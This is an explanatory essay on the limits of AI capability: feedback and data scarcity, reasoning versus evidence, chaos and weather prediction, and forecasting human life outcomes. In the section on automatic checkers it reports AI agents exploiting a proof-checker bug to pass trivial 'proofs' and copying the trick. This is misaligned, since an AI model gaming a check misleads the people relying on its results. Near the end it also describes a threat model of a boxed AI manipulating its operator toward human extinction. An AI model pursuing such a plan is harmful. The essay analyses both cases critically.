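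The RL runs of Khatri and colleagues were predictable, but they used maths problems with checkable answers and a model that had already learned from text. Zhao says that recent successes of RL generally have both features, so these runs are consistent with his account. The latest results in mathematics also fit it. Genewein and colleagues cite hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI produced with AI, many of them in a formal language that lets a computer check the proofs.

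A task's place in the ranking can change, though. When mathematicians translate a proof into a formal language, a computer can check an argument that experts might otherwise dispute. Engineers can write more tests for a program, and a company can start recording outcomes it used to ignore. Zhao accepts that small changes to a problem can move it from one level to another. His ranking therefore predicts where progress will be slow under present conditions. Only tasks for which nobody can obtain better feedback have a lasting limit.

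His argument also limits what the Capabilities Index can show. A benchmark needs answers that someone can grade, so any index built from benchmarks is likely to overrepresent tasks with good feedback. Such an index could rise steadily while models improve much more slowly at tasks like predicting the effects of a new law, where the outcome takes years to appear and nobody can observe what would have happened without the law.

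## How far can reasoning replace new data?

When feedback is scarce or slow, a learner can still think harder about the data it has. How much this helps depends on whether the data contain the answer, even in a form that is hard to see.

According to the data-processing inequality, a rule of information theory, the output of a computation can't carry more information about the world than the data it was given. If someone rolls two dice out of sight and announces that they add up to seven, six combinations are equally likely, and no amount of reasoning will reveal which one came up. Reasoning can still work out what the data already determine. For example, if someone multiplies two prime numbers and announces the product, 8,051, arithmetic is enough to find that the primes were 83 and 97.

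### The falling apple

A famous claim about how much a superintelligence could learn from very little data comes from *That Alien Message*, a 2008 short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligent AI. In the story, the average IQ on Earth is 140, and stars begin to flicker in a pattern that sends one bit per second. The flickering stops after seven weeks, and people have a grid of four million bits. After years of analysis, they have two main theories, one that the grid shows objects in a five-dimensional space and one that it encodes a simple computer program. A second grid arrives ten years after the first, and its first 128 bits are enough to favour the five-dimensional theory. By the fifth grid, physicists can predict almost everything they receive.

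Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple. It might still prefer Newton's theory, but it would be seriously considering Einstein's. Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit, since one new bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability, but he thinks the limit is far above anything people have achieved.

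The number of bits in a picture supports him, but a bit is evidence for one theory over another only if the two disagree about it. A small webcam picture, 640 by 480 pixels with 24 bits each, contains over seven million bits. In Solomonoff's scheme, a law with a 1,000-bit program starts with a weight of 2^−1,000, so 1,000 bits of evidence in its favour would be enough to make it a leading candidate. But the picture would look the same whether Newton or Einstein was right, so its bits don't favour either theory over the other.

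A computational physicist who blogs as titotal rejected the claim in 2023, but granted that a superintelligence could learn a great deal from the first few frames. From two pictures of a slightly rotating apple, it could work out that the apple is a three-dimensional object, and a third would show that the apple's speed changes. After that the returns fall quickly, and frame 2,001 contains almost nothing new.

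The webcam footage might even seem to contradict Newton's claim that all masses attract each other, because the apples would fall side by side without visibly approaching each other. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other so weakly that in ten seconds each would move about a millionth of a millimetre. (titotal's figure is ten times smaller because of an arithmetic slip.) A gentle breeze pushes on them several billion times harder. The footage would also fit other explanations, such as the ground pulling on everything with a constant force, or the camera being aboard an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object about 10^25 times heavier than an apple. When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between masses in a laboratory in 1798, he needed balls of about 160 kilograms, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

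Telling Einstein's theory from Newton's is harder still. At the Earth's surface, the relativistic correction to the strength of gravity is a fraction of about

GM / (Rc²) ≈ 7 × 10^−10

where G is the gravitational constant, M and R are the Earth's mass and radius, and c is the speed of light. Over a fall of one metre, these 7 parts in 10 billion amount to less than a millionth of a millimetre. If each pixel covers a millimetre, the effect is over a million times too small to see. Averaging many frames reduces random error only in proportion to the square root of their number, so it would take about two trillion frames, or more than 2,000 years of video. Even then, Newton's theory could match the result with a slightly heavier Earth, whose mass the viewer does not know.

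If two theories predict the same footage to within the camera's error, watching it does not change the odds between them. A learner that favours Newton's theory over Einstein's by 1,000 to 1 before watching a video of a falling apple will still favour it by 1,000 to 1 afterwards. Only a prior preference, such as one for simpler theories, can rank them. Astronomers eventually distinguished between the theories with other data. Mercury's orbit turns about a hundredth of a degree per century more than Newton's theory predicts, and photographs taken during an eclipse showed the Sun bending starlight as Einstein had calculated.

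Yudkowsky and titotal are partly arguing about different claims. Yudkowsky says that the superintelligence would think of general relativity, while titotal denies that it could infer that the theory is true. The first claim is plausible, because an accelerating spaceship affects an apple just as gravity does, and Einstein built his theory on that equivalence. But a hypothesis is of little practical use if the data can't distinguish it from its rivals. titotal illustrates the article with pictures of an apple and some grass, then reveals that both were generated by software that includes neither Newtonian gravity nor general relativity. In Yudkowsky's story, ten years of brilliant analysis fail to settle a dispute, and 128 bits of new data then settle it.

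### Choosing what to observe

Learners who can design their own experiments often need far fewer observations than those who take whatever data come along. Cavendish, for example, set up heavy balls and a balance to measure gravitational attraction, instead of waiting for a suitable arrangement to occur naturally.

Suppose a type of fuse blows above some current between 0 and 1,000 milliamps, and an engineer wants to find the threshold to within one milliamp. She tests a fuse at 500. If it survives, she tests another at 750, and if it blows, she tries 250. Each test halves the range, and since 2^10 is 1,024, ten tests are enough. If she instead receives records of fuses that others tested at random currents, she needs on the order of 1,000 of them. Even then, the gap between the highest current that a fuse survived and the lowest that blew one is about two milliamps on average. By that stage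 she can predict the results in nearly all new records, so she learns nothing from most of them. Locating the threshold to one part in a million would take 20 chosen tests or about a million random ones.

Halving works because the engineer can always find a test with two equally likely results. A lock with 1,000 possible combinations offers no such test. Each wrong guess rules out only one combination, so even a genius needs about 500 attempts on average, the same as anyone else who never repeats a guess. A safe-cracker who listens to the mechanism can do better, but only because listening gives more information than a wrong guess does.

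Choosing each test from the result of the last can also take longer, because the tests can't run at the same time. If a test took a month, halving the range ten times would take ten months, while 1,000 random tests could all run in the same month. A compromise is to run 31 evenly spaced tests at once, dividing the range into 32 parts, and then run another 31 within the part that contains the answer. This takes 62 tests and two months.

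### Data made by computing

Language models learn mostly from human writing, and Genewein and colleagues report that their need for data is growing faster than the supply of new text. They cite an estimate that suitable text could run out within the decade. Models can generate more text, but training them repeatedly on their own unfiltered output can make them worse. The data-processing inequality implies that this output contains no more information about the world than the model already had, so something else has to separate the good output from the bad.

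DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Its neural network suggested promising moves, and a search explored where they led. Training then made the network more likely to suggest the moves that the search had rated best, which made the next search stronger. This is consistent with the information limit, because the rules of Go already determine who wins from any position under perfect play, just as 8,051 determines its factors. Axioms likewise determine what follows from them, and a computer can verify each step of a proof.

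*Limits to Learning*, an essay on a rationalist forum, warns against expecting the same outside games. Simulated games are as good as real ones because people invented the rules, but nobody knows all the rules of the real world.

A simulator can still produce useful data about the physical world, up to the limit of its accuracy. Suppose a robot learns to throw a ball at a target ten metres away, in a simulator whose gravity is 1% too weak. After a billion throws, it hits the simulated target every time, but a real ball would land 10 centimetres short. More simulated throws won't help until a real throw reveals the error and engineers correct the simulator. Genewein and colleagues doubt that anyone can simulate new organisms or complex weather precisely enough over long periods.

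Automatic checkers have the same weakness. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which Paglieri and colleagues asked a group of AI agents to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Others copied the trick, though several agents protested and tried to alert the organisers. The checker accepted the "proofs", but they gave no evidence about the original conjectures, and more computing would only have produced more such proofs.

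Genewein and colleagues think that a shortage of data could slow AI progress without stopping it, because simulation, interaction and filtered model output can all supply more data as computing power grows. Their view is most plausible for mathematics and code, where results are easy to check, and least plausible for fields such as medicine.

### The abstraction barrier

Even with plenty of data, AI systems might be unable to form new concepts, a possible limit called the abstraction barrier in the DeepMind report. Human writing already divides the world into concepts such as force and cause, and language models learn these concepts from it. Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote the DeepMind report, proposed that models trained this way may be unable to go beyond human concepts. He argues that computation alone can't discover basic concepts, because an agent with experience has to connect symbols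 to physical reality.

Genewein and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which a modern model is trained on the usual quantity of text, but the text contains only the scientific knowledge of the time before Newton. The model would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism, and they think it very unlikely that it could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics.

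A model trained only on a library from before Newton would probably fail to arrive at Einstein's theory, but such a library lacks data as well as concepts. It doesn't contain the later measurements of Mercury's orbit, electricity and the speed of light. Human physicists needed more than two centuries and many new instruments to get from Newton's theory to Einstein's, so the model's failure would not show that it lacked an ability that people have.

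The report gives two replies of its own. Many AI systems working together might far exceed human abilities even if each one stayed near the human level, although this would go around the barrier without removing it. Systems that learn by acting in the world might form concepts from raw observations, as people do. The report leaves open whether current models can already go beyond human concepts.

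### Models that know only the past

A fairer test would give a model the data a discoverer had and withhold only the discovery. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) argues that in many scientific revolutions the data were available before the insight. It suggests giving an AI all the scientific data from before 1905 and asking it to discover special relativity. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model with knowledge up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

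*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that telling a modern model to ignore everything after 1911 does not work reliably. Several teams have therefore trained models from scratch on old text. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They raise Hassabis's question but report no attempt to answer it.

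Their closest experiment tested whether the model could program, which it could not have learned from its training text. They showed it short programs in Python, a modern programming language, then gave it new problems with 100 attempts at each. It solved only a few, with one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In one case, it was shown a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus. Larger models did slightly better. This is modest evidence that a model can go beyond its training text, though the examples supplied most of what it needed.

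The historical models are too weak for Hassabis's test to tell us much yet. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, introduced TypewriterLM and compared it with other models on multiple-choice questions in school science, where guessing would score about 25%:

| Model | Training text up to | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
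| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

A model that does little better than guessing on the harder school questions would fail to discover relativity whether or not an abstraction barrier exists.

A success could also be misleading, because collections of old text can include modern facts from misdated documents, new introductions and editors' footnotes. Despite filtering, Talkie learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. One overlooked footnote about curved space could give a model the answer to Hassabis's question.

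Better historical models will be hard to build. Levine and colleagues found that models learned only 30% as efficiently from text transcribed by conventional scanning software as from human transcriptions, or about 70% as efficiently after simple cleaning. They estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. A much stronger model would probably have to learn more from each page.

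*TimeCapsule* (2026) describes a model whose training data ends in 1875 and which interpreted the word "computer" as something related to an enlarged lung. The paper attributes this to texts of the period, which mostly mentioned computation in connection with life insurance and deaths from disease, and treats the answer as a logical inference from the concepts of the time. But the answer may only show a weak model following loose associations, since "computer" already meant a person who does calculations in 1875.

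### Accumulated trial and error

*Limits to Learning* argues that individual humans are also much less inventive than their achievements suggest. Drawing on Joseph Henrich's 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success*, it attributes most human ability to imitation. People copy solutions that earlier generations found by trial and error, and only occasionally add one of their own. European explorers starved in the Arctic because they had not learned from the Inuit how to build igloos and hunt the local animals. Einstein could draw on Maxwell's equations, Riemann's geometry and experiments on the speed of light. By the same reasoning, an AI would have to fail many times before it succeeded at something unprecedented, however intelligent it was.

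However, some of the essay's examples suggest that reasoning can sometimes replace new data. Unlike the explorers, who needed facts about snow and seals that they couldn't have worked out in London, the Romans needed no new observations to invent a number system with a zero. They never did, although anyone could have tested one by doing sums. In another of the essay's examples, Einstein never thought of putting wheels on his suitcase, although both were available. If useful ideas can go undiscovered for centuries when people already have everything needed to find them, then faster and more thorough thinking could find many of them without new data. This supports Yudkowsky's view that people leave much of their evidence unused.

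AI systems also start with much of the written record, and copies can share what each learns from its failures. They still have to learn from failures where the written record does not contain the answer.

### Waiting for results

New ideas about the physical world need physical tests, a constraint that Genewein and colleagues call the embodied bottleneck. An AI may propose laws of physics or biological mechanisms at digital speed, but chemical reactions take time and heavy objects are slow to move. If progress depends on such tests, it could be limited to the pace of experiments, however fast computers become.

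How much experiments slow progress depends on whether intelligence can reduce the number needed. Suppose a ten-year project consists of four years of thinking and six year-long experiments, each of which depends on the one before. Infinitely fast thinking would shorten the project to six years. If that thinking were also good enough to make four of the experiments unnecessary, the project would take two years.

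Some experiments have a minimum length. To find out whether a cancer drug helps patients survive at least five years, doctors have to follow patients for five years, unless an earlier sign, such as a shrinking tumour, reliably predicts survival. Checking whether the sign is reliable also takes long trials, but doctors may already have records from old ones.

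## How far ahead can the physical world be predicted?

Sometimes people can't predict a result even though they know every law that determines it. The usual reason is chaos, meaning that small differences in a system's starting state grow exponentially. Forecasts of a chaotic system become less accurate further into the future, and beyond the prediction horizon they are no better than the long-run average. More thinking can't extend this horizon if the uncertainty comes from the measurements, and better measurements extend it surprisingly little.

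### Twelve bounces of a pinball

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, calculated the prediction horizon for a simplified game of pinball. Three disks, each with a radius R of 2 centimetres, stand in a triangle with gaps L of 5 centimetres between them. The ball moves at constant speed, without friction, and the player tries to keep it bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

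Suppose two balls approach a disk along parallel paths a tiny distance δ apart. Because the disk is curved, they hit it at points where the surface faces in slightly different directions. The difference is at least δ/R radians, and reflection doubles it. By the time the balls have crossed the gap to the next disk, the distance between them is at least

(2L/R) × δ = 5δ

Each bounce therefore multiplies the uncertainty in the ball's position by at least five. An uncertainty of 10^−10 metres, about the width of an atom, grows to at least 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody could tell whether the ball would hit the next disk or miss it.

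AI Impacts overstates the quantum limit when it concludes that no intelligence could predict more than 12 bounces. It assumes that quantum mechanics makes it impossible to position the ball more precisely than the width of an atom. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle restricts how precisely an object can have both a position and a velocity, but the restriction weakens as the object's mass increases. For an 80-gram steel ball moving at a metre per second, it would allow about ten million times more precision than AI Impacts assumes. That extra precision would add only about ten bounces, and heat and the roughness of real surfaces would probably make the ball's path unpredictable much sooner.

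### Why precision buys so little

The same calculation works for any system in which errors grow at a steady rate. If an error doubles every d days, an initial error e grows to e × 2^(T/d) after T days. The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size E, which happens at

T = d × log₂(E/e)

If errors double every d days, reducing the initial error to a tenth extends the forecast by d × log₂ 10 days, or about 3.3 doubling times. With a doubling time of two days, instruments ten times better extend the forecast by 6.6 days, instruments a thousand times better by 20 days, and instruments a million times better by 40 days. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) describes this as a logarithmic return on precision.

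*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) demonstrates how little greater precision extends predictions, using a simple rule: square a number, subtract 1.9, and repeat. With an initial error of 10^−10, predictions stayed reasonably accurate for 49 steps. With an initial error a million times smaller, they stayed accurate for 74. Reducing the original error by a factor of 10^25 made predictions last only about three times as long.

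In practice, the prediction horizon depends on how fast errors grow, which varies enormously between systems. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) estimates that errors in predicting the movement of the Earth's mantle would take at least 100,000 years to grow by a factor of 2.7. In networks of neurons that behave chaotically, the same growth typically takes less than a second.

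The gains are slow, but the formula sets no final limit. Each tenfold improvement in measurement adds the same number of days, so a civilisation with ever better instruments could extend its forecasts forever. Weather forecasts, however, may have a limit that better instruments could not overcome.

### Lorenz's argument for a finite horizon

Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist and a founder of chaos theory, argued in 1969 that weather forecasts could have a fixed time limit, however small the initial error. The atmosphere contains motions of every size, from gusts to weather systems thousands of kilometres wide, and the small ones change fastest. An error in the small motions soon makes them unpredictable, then spreads to larger ones and eventually to the weather systems that forecasters care about.

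Suppose an error takes one day to spread from motions 500 kilometres wide to motions 1,000 kilometres wide. In a standard theory of turbulence, each step between smaller sizes takes 63% as long as the next step up. Forecasters who can observe motions down to 500 kilometres get one day of warning before the error reaches the largest motions. Observing down to 250 kilometres adds 0.63 days, down to 125 kilometres adds 0.40, and so on:

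1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + … ≈ 2.7 days

Observations down to one kilometre would already give almost all of this. Perfect knowledge of everything smaller would add less than 40 minutes.

The sum stays finite only if the small motions are energetic enough. If the energy of motions with wavenumber k (the number of waves per unit of distance) falls as k^−p, the time for each step is proportional to k^((p−3)/2). With p = 5/3, the steps get shorter, as in the example. With p = 3, they all take equally long, so observing ever smaller motions would extend the forecast without limit. *A New Theoretical Framework for Understanding Multiscale Atmospheric Predictability* (Sun and Zhang, 2020) links the growth of forecast errors to this distribution of energy. In the real atmosphere, p is about 3 for large weather systems and changes to about 5/3 for motions smaller than around 400 kilometres. Better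 observations should therefore extend the forecast steadily at first and then hardly at all.

Lorenz's model left out important physics, including friction and the temperature contrasts that drive storms. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) notes that he later acknowledged this. It also traces the popular two-week figure to a different source, a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues that extrapolated from an early computer model in which errors doubled every five days. The claim that the horizon is finite and the estimate of its length therefore need separate support.

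### How much better observations could add

Zhang, Sun and colleagues, in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019), used two modern global weather models to estimate how far ahead midlatitude weather can be predicted. According to Penn State, where Zhang worked, day-to-day forecasts were reliable for nine or ten days, and new technology could add another four or five. The group's *Reply to "Comments on 'What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?'"* (2020) responds to the meteorologists Žagar and Szunyogh, who had questioned the study's methods and experiments. It gives five days as the most that forecasters could gain by cutting the error in a forecast's starting conditions to a tenth, even with a nearly perfect model.

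If errors grew exponentially, doubling every 36 hours, a tenfold reduction in the initial error would also extend forecasts by five days. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) reports doubling times of 33 to 37 hours for several AI weather models, which would give almost the same gain. The five-day gain therefore doesn't show that Lorenz was right about a finite horizon. Testing that requires making the initial error much smaller still and seeing whether the gains shrink.

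*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows two physics-based models in which the tiniest initial differences grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two, so most of the benefit of more precise initial conditions soon disappears. This is the butterfly effect in the strict sense, as opposed to ordinary exponential growth.

Some estimates put the limit of weather prediction beyond two weeks. Vonich and Hakim cite simulations detailed enough to include thunderstorms, in which errors stopped growing after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Averaging many forecasts can also cancel some of the random error and keep predictions useful for up to about 23 days.

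### AI models without butterflies

AI weather models now match or beat physics-based models on many measures of skill. They learn from about 40 years of records how the atmosphere changes over the next few hours, then apply what they have learned repeatedly to forecast further ahead. Hassanzadeh and colleagues recall that Lorenz and others doubted that learning from records would work, and that one estimate put the data needed at 10^30 years. The models' success shows that at least one confident claim about the limits of weather prediction was badly wrong. The doubters were thinking of a forecaster who looks for a past day almost identical to today, but neural networks can learn a smooth rule and apply what they learn about storms in one region to another.

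Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, compared the AI model Pangu-Weather with a physics-based model called ICON. They ran each model from slightly different starting states and measured how fast its forecasts separated. Tiny differences grew very quickly in ICON but slowly in Pangu-Weather. Their group at LMU Munich concludes that the AI model would greatly overestimate how predictable the atmosphere is. Sidik explains in the science magazine *Eos* that this hardly affects today's forecasts, because current measurement errors are too large for the butterfly effect to matter much.

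Newer models, which produce a range of possible forecasts instead of one, have not clearly solved the problem. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 50 forecasts from each of four such models. In all four, the differences between forecasts spread from small to large scales, as Lorenz would have expected, but the paper concludes that the models are poor at reproducing the fast initial growth at small scales. The evidence for this weakness is thin. In three of the models, the small-scale differences were already about as large as they could get at the start, so they had no room to grow. Only the fourth, NeuralGCM, started with much smaller differences and failed to amplify them. All the forecasts also began on the same day in June 2021.

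Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the missing butterfly effect to the training data, which leave out small and fast motions. They tested this on a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on only the slow variables at long intervals forecast them well and showed no butterfly effect. When networks of the same design were trained on all the variables at short intervals, tiny errors grew rapidly, and forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. Leaving out detail helped because the first networks could learn the average influence of the fast variables without errors in those variables spreading into the forecast.

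The team found a similar pattern in four published versions of Pangu-Weather, which advance the weather by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. The 24-hour version had useful skill for 9.3 days but no butterfly effect. The 1-hour version had rapid error growth but useful skill for only 2.0 days. Some of that loss may arise because it has to run 24 times as often, which gives its own mistakes more chances to build up, so the toy atmosphere is a cleaner test.

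A predictor can do better by ignoring details, at least while its data is imperfect and its computing power is limited. But an AI weather model that lacks the butterfly effect can't show whether the real atmosphere lacks it too.

### Thirty-day forecasts made with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim's results seem to break the two-week limit. They used GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, to run a forecast from a recorded state of the atmosphere. They then compared the forecast with the weather that followed, calculated which changes to the starting state would have reduced the error, and repeated the process many times.

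The adjustment cut the error at ten days by 86% on average across 732 starting times in 2020. In a smaller set of 61 forecasts, useful skill lasted for 27.5 days, and some measurable skill remained at 33 days. An adjusted forecast was about as accurate on day 15 as an ordinary one on day 5.

However, the 61 starting states were fitted to the weather of the following 32 days, so all 27.5 days of useful skill fell within the period used for fitting. The 732 forecasts were fitted to only 14 days and stayed better than ordinary forecasts until about day 30. But a forecast that closely matches the weather up to day 14 is much like a new forecast that starts on day 14, so it should have some skill afterwards. Vonich and Hakim say they cannot find such starting states in real time. They claim only that these states exist, and they take this as evidence that small errors may have little influence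 on large weather systems.

The existence of a good starting state is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the adjustments can compensate for errors in the model. Someone with a record of 12 pinball bounces could find a launch in a computer simulation that hits the same disks in the same order, even if the simulated disks were slightly out of place. That launch would be poor evidence of where the real ball began. GraphCast's starting state has about 10.8 million adjustable numbers, which provide many ways to compensate for the model's errors. When Vonich and Hakim put their adjusted states into Pangu-Weather, the error on day four fell by only 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. They suggest that part of the gap arose because Pangu-Weather could use only some of the adjusted data.

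Vonich and Hakim's follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), strengthens the doubts. They left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast itself, separately for each of 36 dates. Changing about 90,000 parameters, 0.25% of the model's total, cut the ten-day forecast error by 86%. Changing only 1,536 cut it by 71%. We therefore can't tell from the fit to past weather whether the original error was in the starting state or in the model.

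To separate the two, Vonich and Hakim then accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved the forecasts of both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. Under this condition, the new starting states alone improved GraphCast's forecasts by 31%, down from 79% without it, and Pangu-Weather's by 21%, up from 14%. These gains are more likely than the earlier ones to reflect real errors in the recorded weather, although the two models may share some faults. Vonich and Hakim now say that their follow-up "raises uncertainty" about whether the 30-day result is evidence for a longer natural limit. For now, the evidence for a limit of roughly two to three weeks is stronger, though it comes largely from physics-based models that have flaws of their own.

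### Why averages stay predictable

We can forecast that July in Paris will be warmer than January, but not whether it will rain there on a particular day next July. Chaos makes today's weather useless for predicting the weather on a given day next year. Long-run statistics like average temperature remain predictable because they depend on lasting conditions, such as the sun's angle in each season, and not on the exact starting state.

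Averaging also cancels much of the remaining variation. Suppose the temperature on a July day typically differs from normal by 3 degrees, and days more than five days apart are nearly independent. The average over 30 Julys will typically differ from normal by only about 0.2 degrees. If lasting conditions change, such as when carbon dioxide in the air increases, scientists can estimate how the average will shift without forecasting any particular day.

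The irreducible error of a weather forecast rises the further ahead it is made, but only up to a point. If it rains on 30% of July days, a forecaster who always gives a 30% chance of rain has an average log loss of 0.88 bits per day, even for forecasts made years in advance.

Heninger and Johnson warn that some chaotic systems don't have such dependable statistics. The statistics may change unpredictably, or the system may settle into one of several long-run patterns depending on how it starts. For example, if a pinball can fall into either of two closed chambers, its long-run statistics will depend on which chamber it enters, and it may be impossible to predict which one that will be.

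Learning the statistics of the present climate is easier than learning how they would change. Hassanzadeh and colleagues report that AI models trained on simplified output from detailed climate simulations can closely reproduce the main statistics of those simulations. But they cite toy models that were trained on incomplete data and failed to predict how a system responds when its external conditions change.

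### Does a limit on prediction limit what an agent can do?

Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos puts provable limits on some abilities, even for a superintelligence with unlimited computing power. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* goes further. It defines intelligence largely as the ability to predict and plan, and concludes that superintelligent machines may be only slightly better than people, if at all.

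Critics reply that intelligent agents rarely need to predict chaotic systems far ahead, because they can choose plans that avoid the unpredictable part or keep correcting their course. Professional pinball players, for example, catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers, and repeat. AI Impacts itself describes this strategy, so both sides agree that players can become very good at pinball even though nobody can predict the ball's free bounces for long.

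Correction works if it happens before the error grows too large. Suppose a player can now locate the ball to within 0.1 millimetres and nudge it back on course. Without further correction, the error grows to 0.5 millimetres after one bounce, 2.5 after two, 12.5 after three and 62.5 after four. A player who measures and corrects at least once every three bounces can keep the error below the 20-millimetre radius of a disk and the ball in play indefinitely. If the player could only launch the ball, the error would exceed that radius by the fourth bounce.

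Correction removes the need for long-range prediction but requires a steady supply of new data. Because each bounce multiplies the uncertainty by five, the player needs at least log₂ 5 (about 2.3) bits of new information per bounce to stay in control, and reasoning cannot reduce this minimum. The corrections must also be strong enough and arrive before the error becomes too large. AI Impacts considers the weather partly controllable by methods such as cloud seeding, but only if the people in charge adjust their actions every day.

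Heninger's argument is strongest against plans that leave no chance for correction. AI Impacts gives the example of an AI confined to a box that says something to its operator, which slightly changes the operator's tone of voice in their next conversation and starts a long chain of events that ends with someone building the machines the AI needs to kill everyone. However intelligent it was, an AI that couldn't observe or influence the later steps could not plan such a chain. An AI that could keep talking to people and see how they responded would not need to plan the whole chain in advance.

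Many other plans need only statistics. An engineer who designs a roof has to know how heavy the snow might get over 50 years, but not the date of the heaviest snowfall. A better engineer could find a cheaper or stronger design from the same weather records, so chaos in the weather doesn't limit that skill.

The broader conclusion of *Limits of the Technological Singularity* therefore doesn't follow from its calculations. They show that the prediction horizon grows slowly with precision, but they don't show that the value of an agent's plans also grows slowly. People have become far more capable over the course of history despite facing the same chaos. The paper also acknowledges that small advantages can matter a great deal. It gives the example of a machine that could dominate trading by predicting the stock market five seconds further ahead than its rivals.

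AI Impacts doubts Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman's proposal that people with specialised AI tools could compete with a superintelligence, because high intelligence is less useful for long-term goals than for short-term ones. Part of Barak and Edelman's evidence is that Swedish doctors, lawyers and economists score higher on cognitive tests than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts replies that the extra benefit of intelligence may shrink in chaotic situations without disappearing, and that people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable.

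## How far can human lives and world events be predicted?

Nobody has equations for school grades or elections like the ones weather forecasters use for the air, and people, unlike the weather, can read a forecast and change their plans. To find out how predictable human affairs are, researchers often run contests in which many forecasters attempt the same task.

### Six outcomes for 4,242 families

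The Future of Families and Child Wellbeing Study, formerly called Fragile Families, follows thousands of children born in large American cities around 2000. Its researchers collected data at birth and at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15, from parents, teachers and eventually the children. In 2017, while the age-15 data were still private, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues ran a contest called the Fragile Families Challenge, which they describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020).

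The organisers gave entrants 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, covering the years until the child was 9, and the results at age 15 for half the families. The task was to predict six results for the rest: the child's grade point average (GPA), the child's perseverance, the family's material hardship, whether the family had faced eviction, whether the main caregiver had lost a job, and whether that caregiver had taken part in job training. Valid entries came from 160 teams, many of which used machine learning.

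The score was R², defined as

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from always predicting the average)

R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. The best entries reached about 0.2 for GPA and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 makes the typical error only 11% smaller than it would be with no information about the family. A simple regression did nearly as well as the best entries using four variables: the mother's race, education and marital status at the birth, and a measure of the same outcome, or a closely related one, at age 9.

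The teams used very different methods, but their predictions were much closer to each other than to the truth, and combining them hardly helped. The size of the error depended mostly on the family and only slightly on the method. This suggests that the teams had found most of what anyone could learn from these data with the methods of the time, but it doesn't explain why the predictions were so far off. Sara McLanahan, one of the organisers, told Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2020) that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories lack some important variables.

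For events that either happen or don't, predictions can also be useful despite a low R². Suppose 10% of families have a 20% risk of eviction and the rest have a 4% risk. A predictor that gave every family's exact risk would have an R² of only about 0.04, but it could identify a group with five times the risk of the others.

### What the data left out

To find out where the errors came from, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families. They deliberately chose many children whose GPA was far above or below the prediction of the best entry. They divide the expected squared error into two parts:

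expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error is the spread of outcomes among children whose recorded data are identical. Learning error, the equivalent of excess loss, comes from estimating the average outcome of such children incorrectly.

Some of the irreducible error came from events after age 9. A girl the researchers call Bella had a happy childhood with married parents who held steady jobs. Then her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually dropped out of high school. Charles, who attended an online school, had a predicted GPA of 3.15 but reported 1.75. During the term the reported GPA covered, he had moved from the dining room to the basement, where he often played video games. His mother soon ended the arrangement and his grades recovered.

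Other errors came from gaps in the survey. While Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities, an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school every morning, and her grandparents' address let her attend a better school. The survey recorded none of this, and her GPA of 3.75 was well above the predicted 3.04. When asked at age 9 how close she felt to her mother, Hennessey chose "not very close", the lowest of four options. Her answer didn't show that the two fought physically, or that her mother sometimes threw her out of the house. Her GPA was 1.25, compared with a prediction of 2.71.

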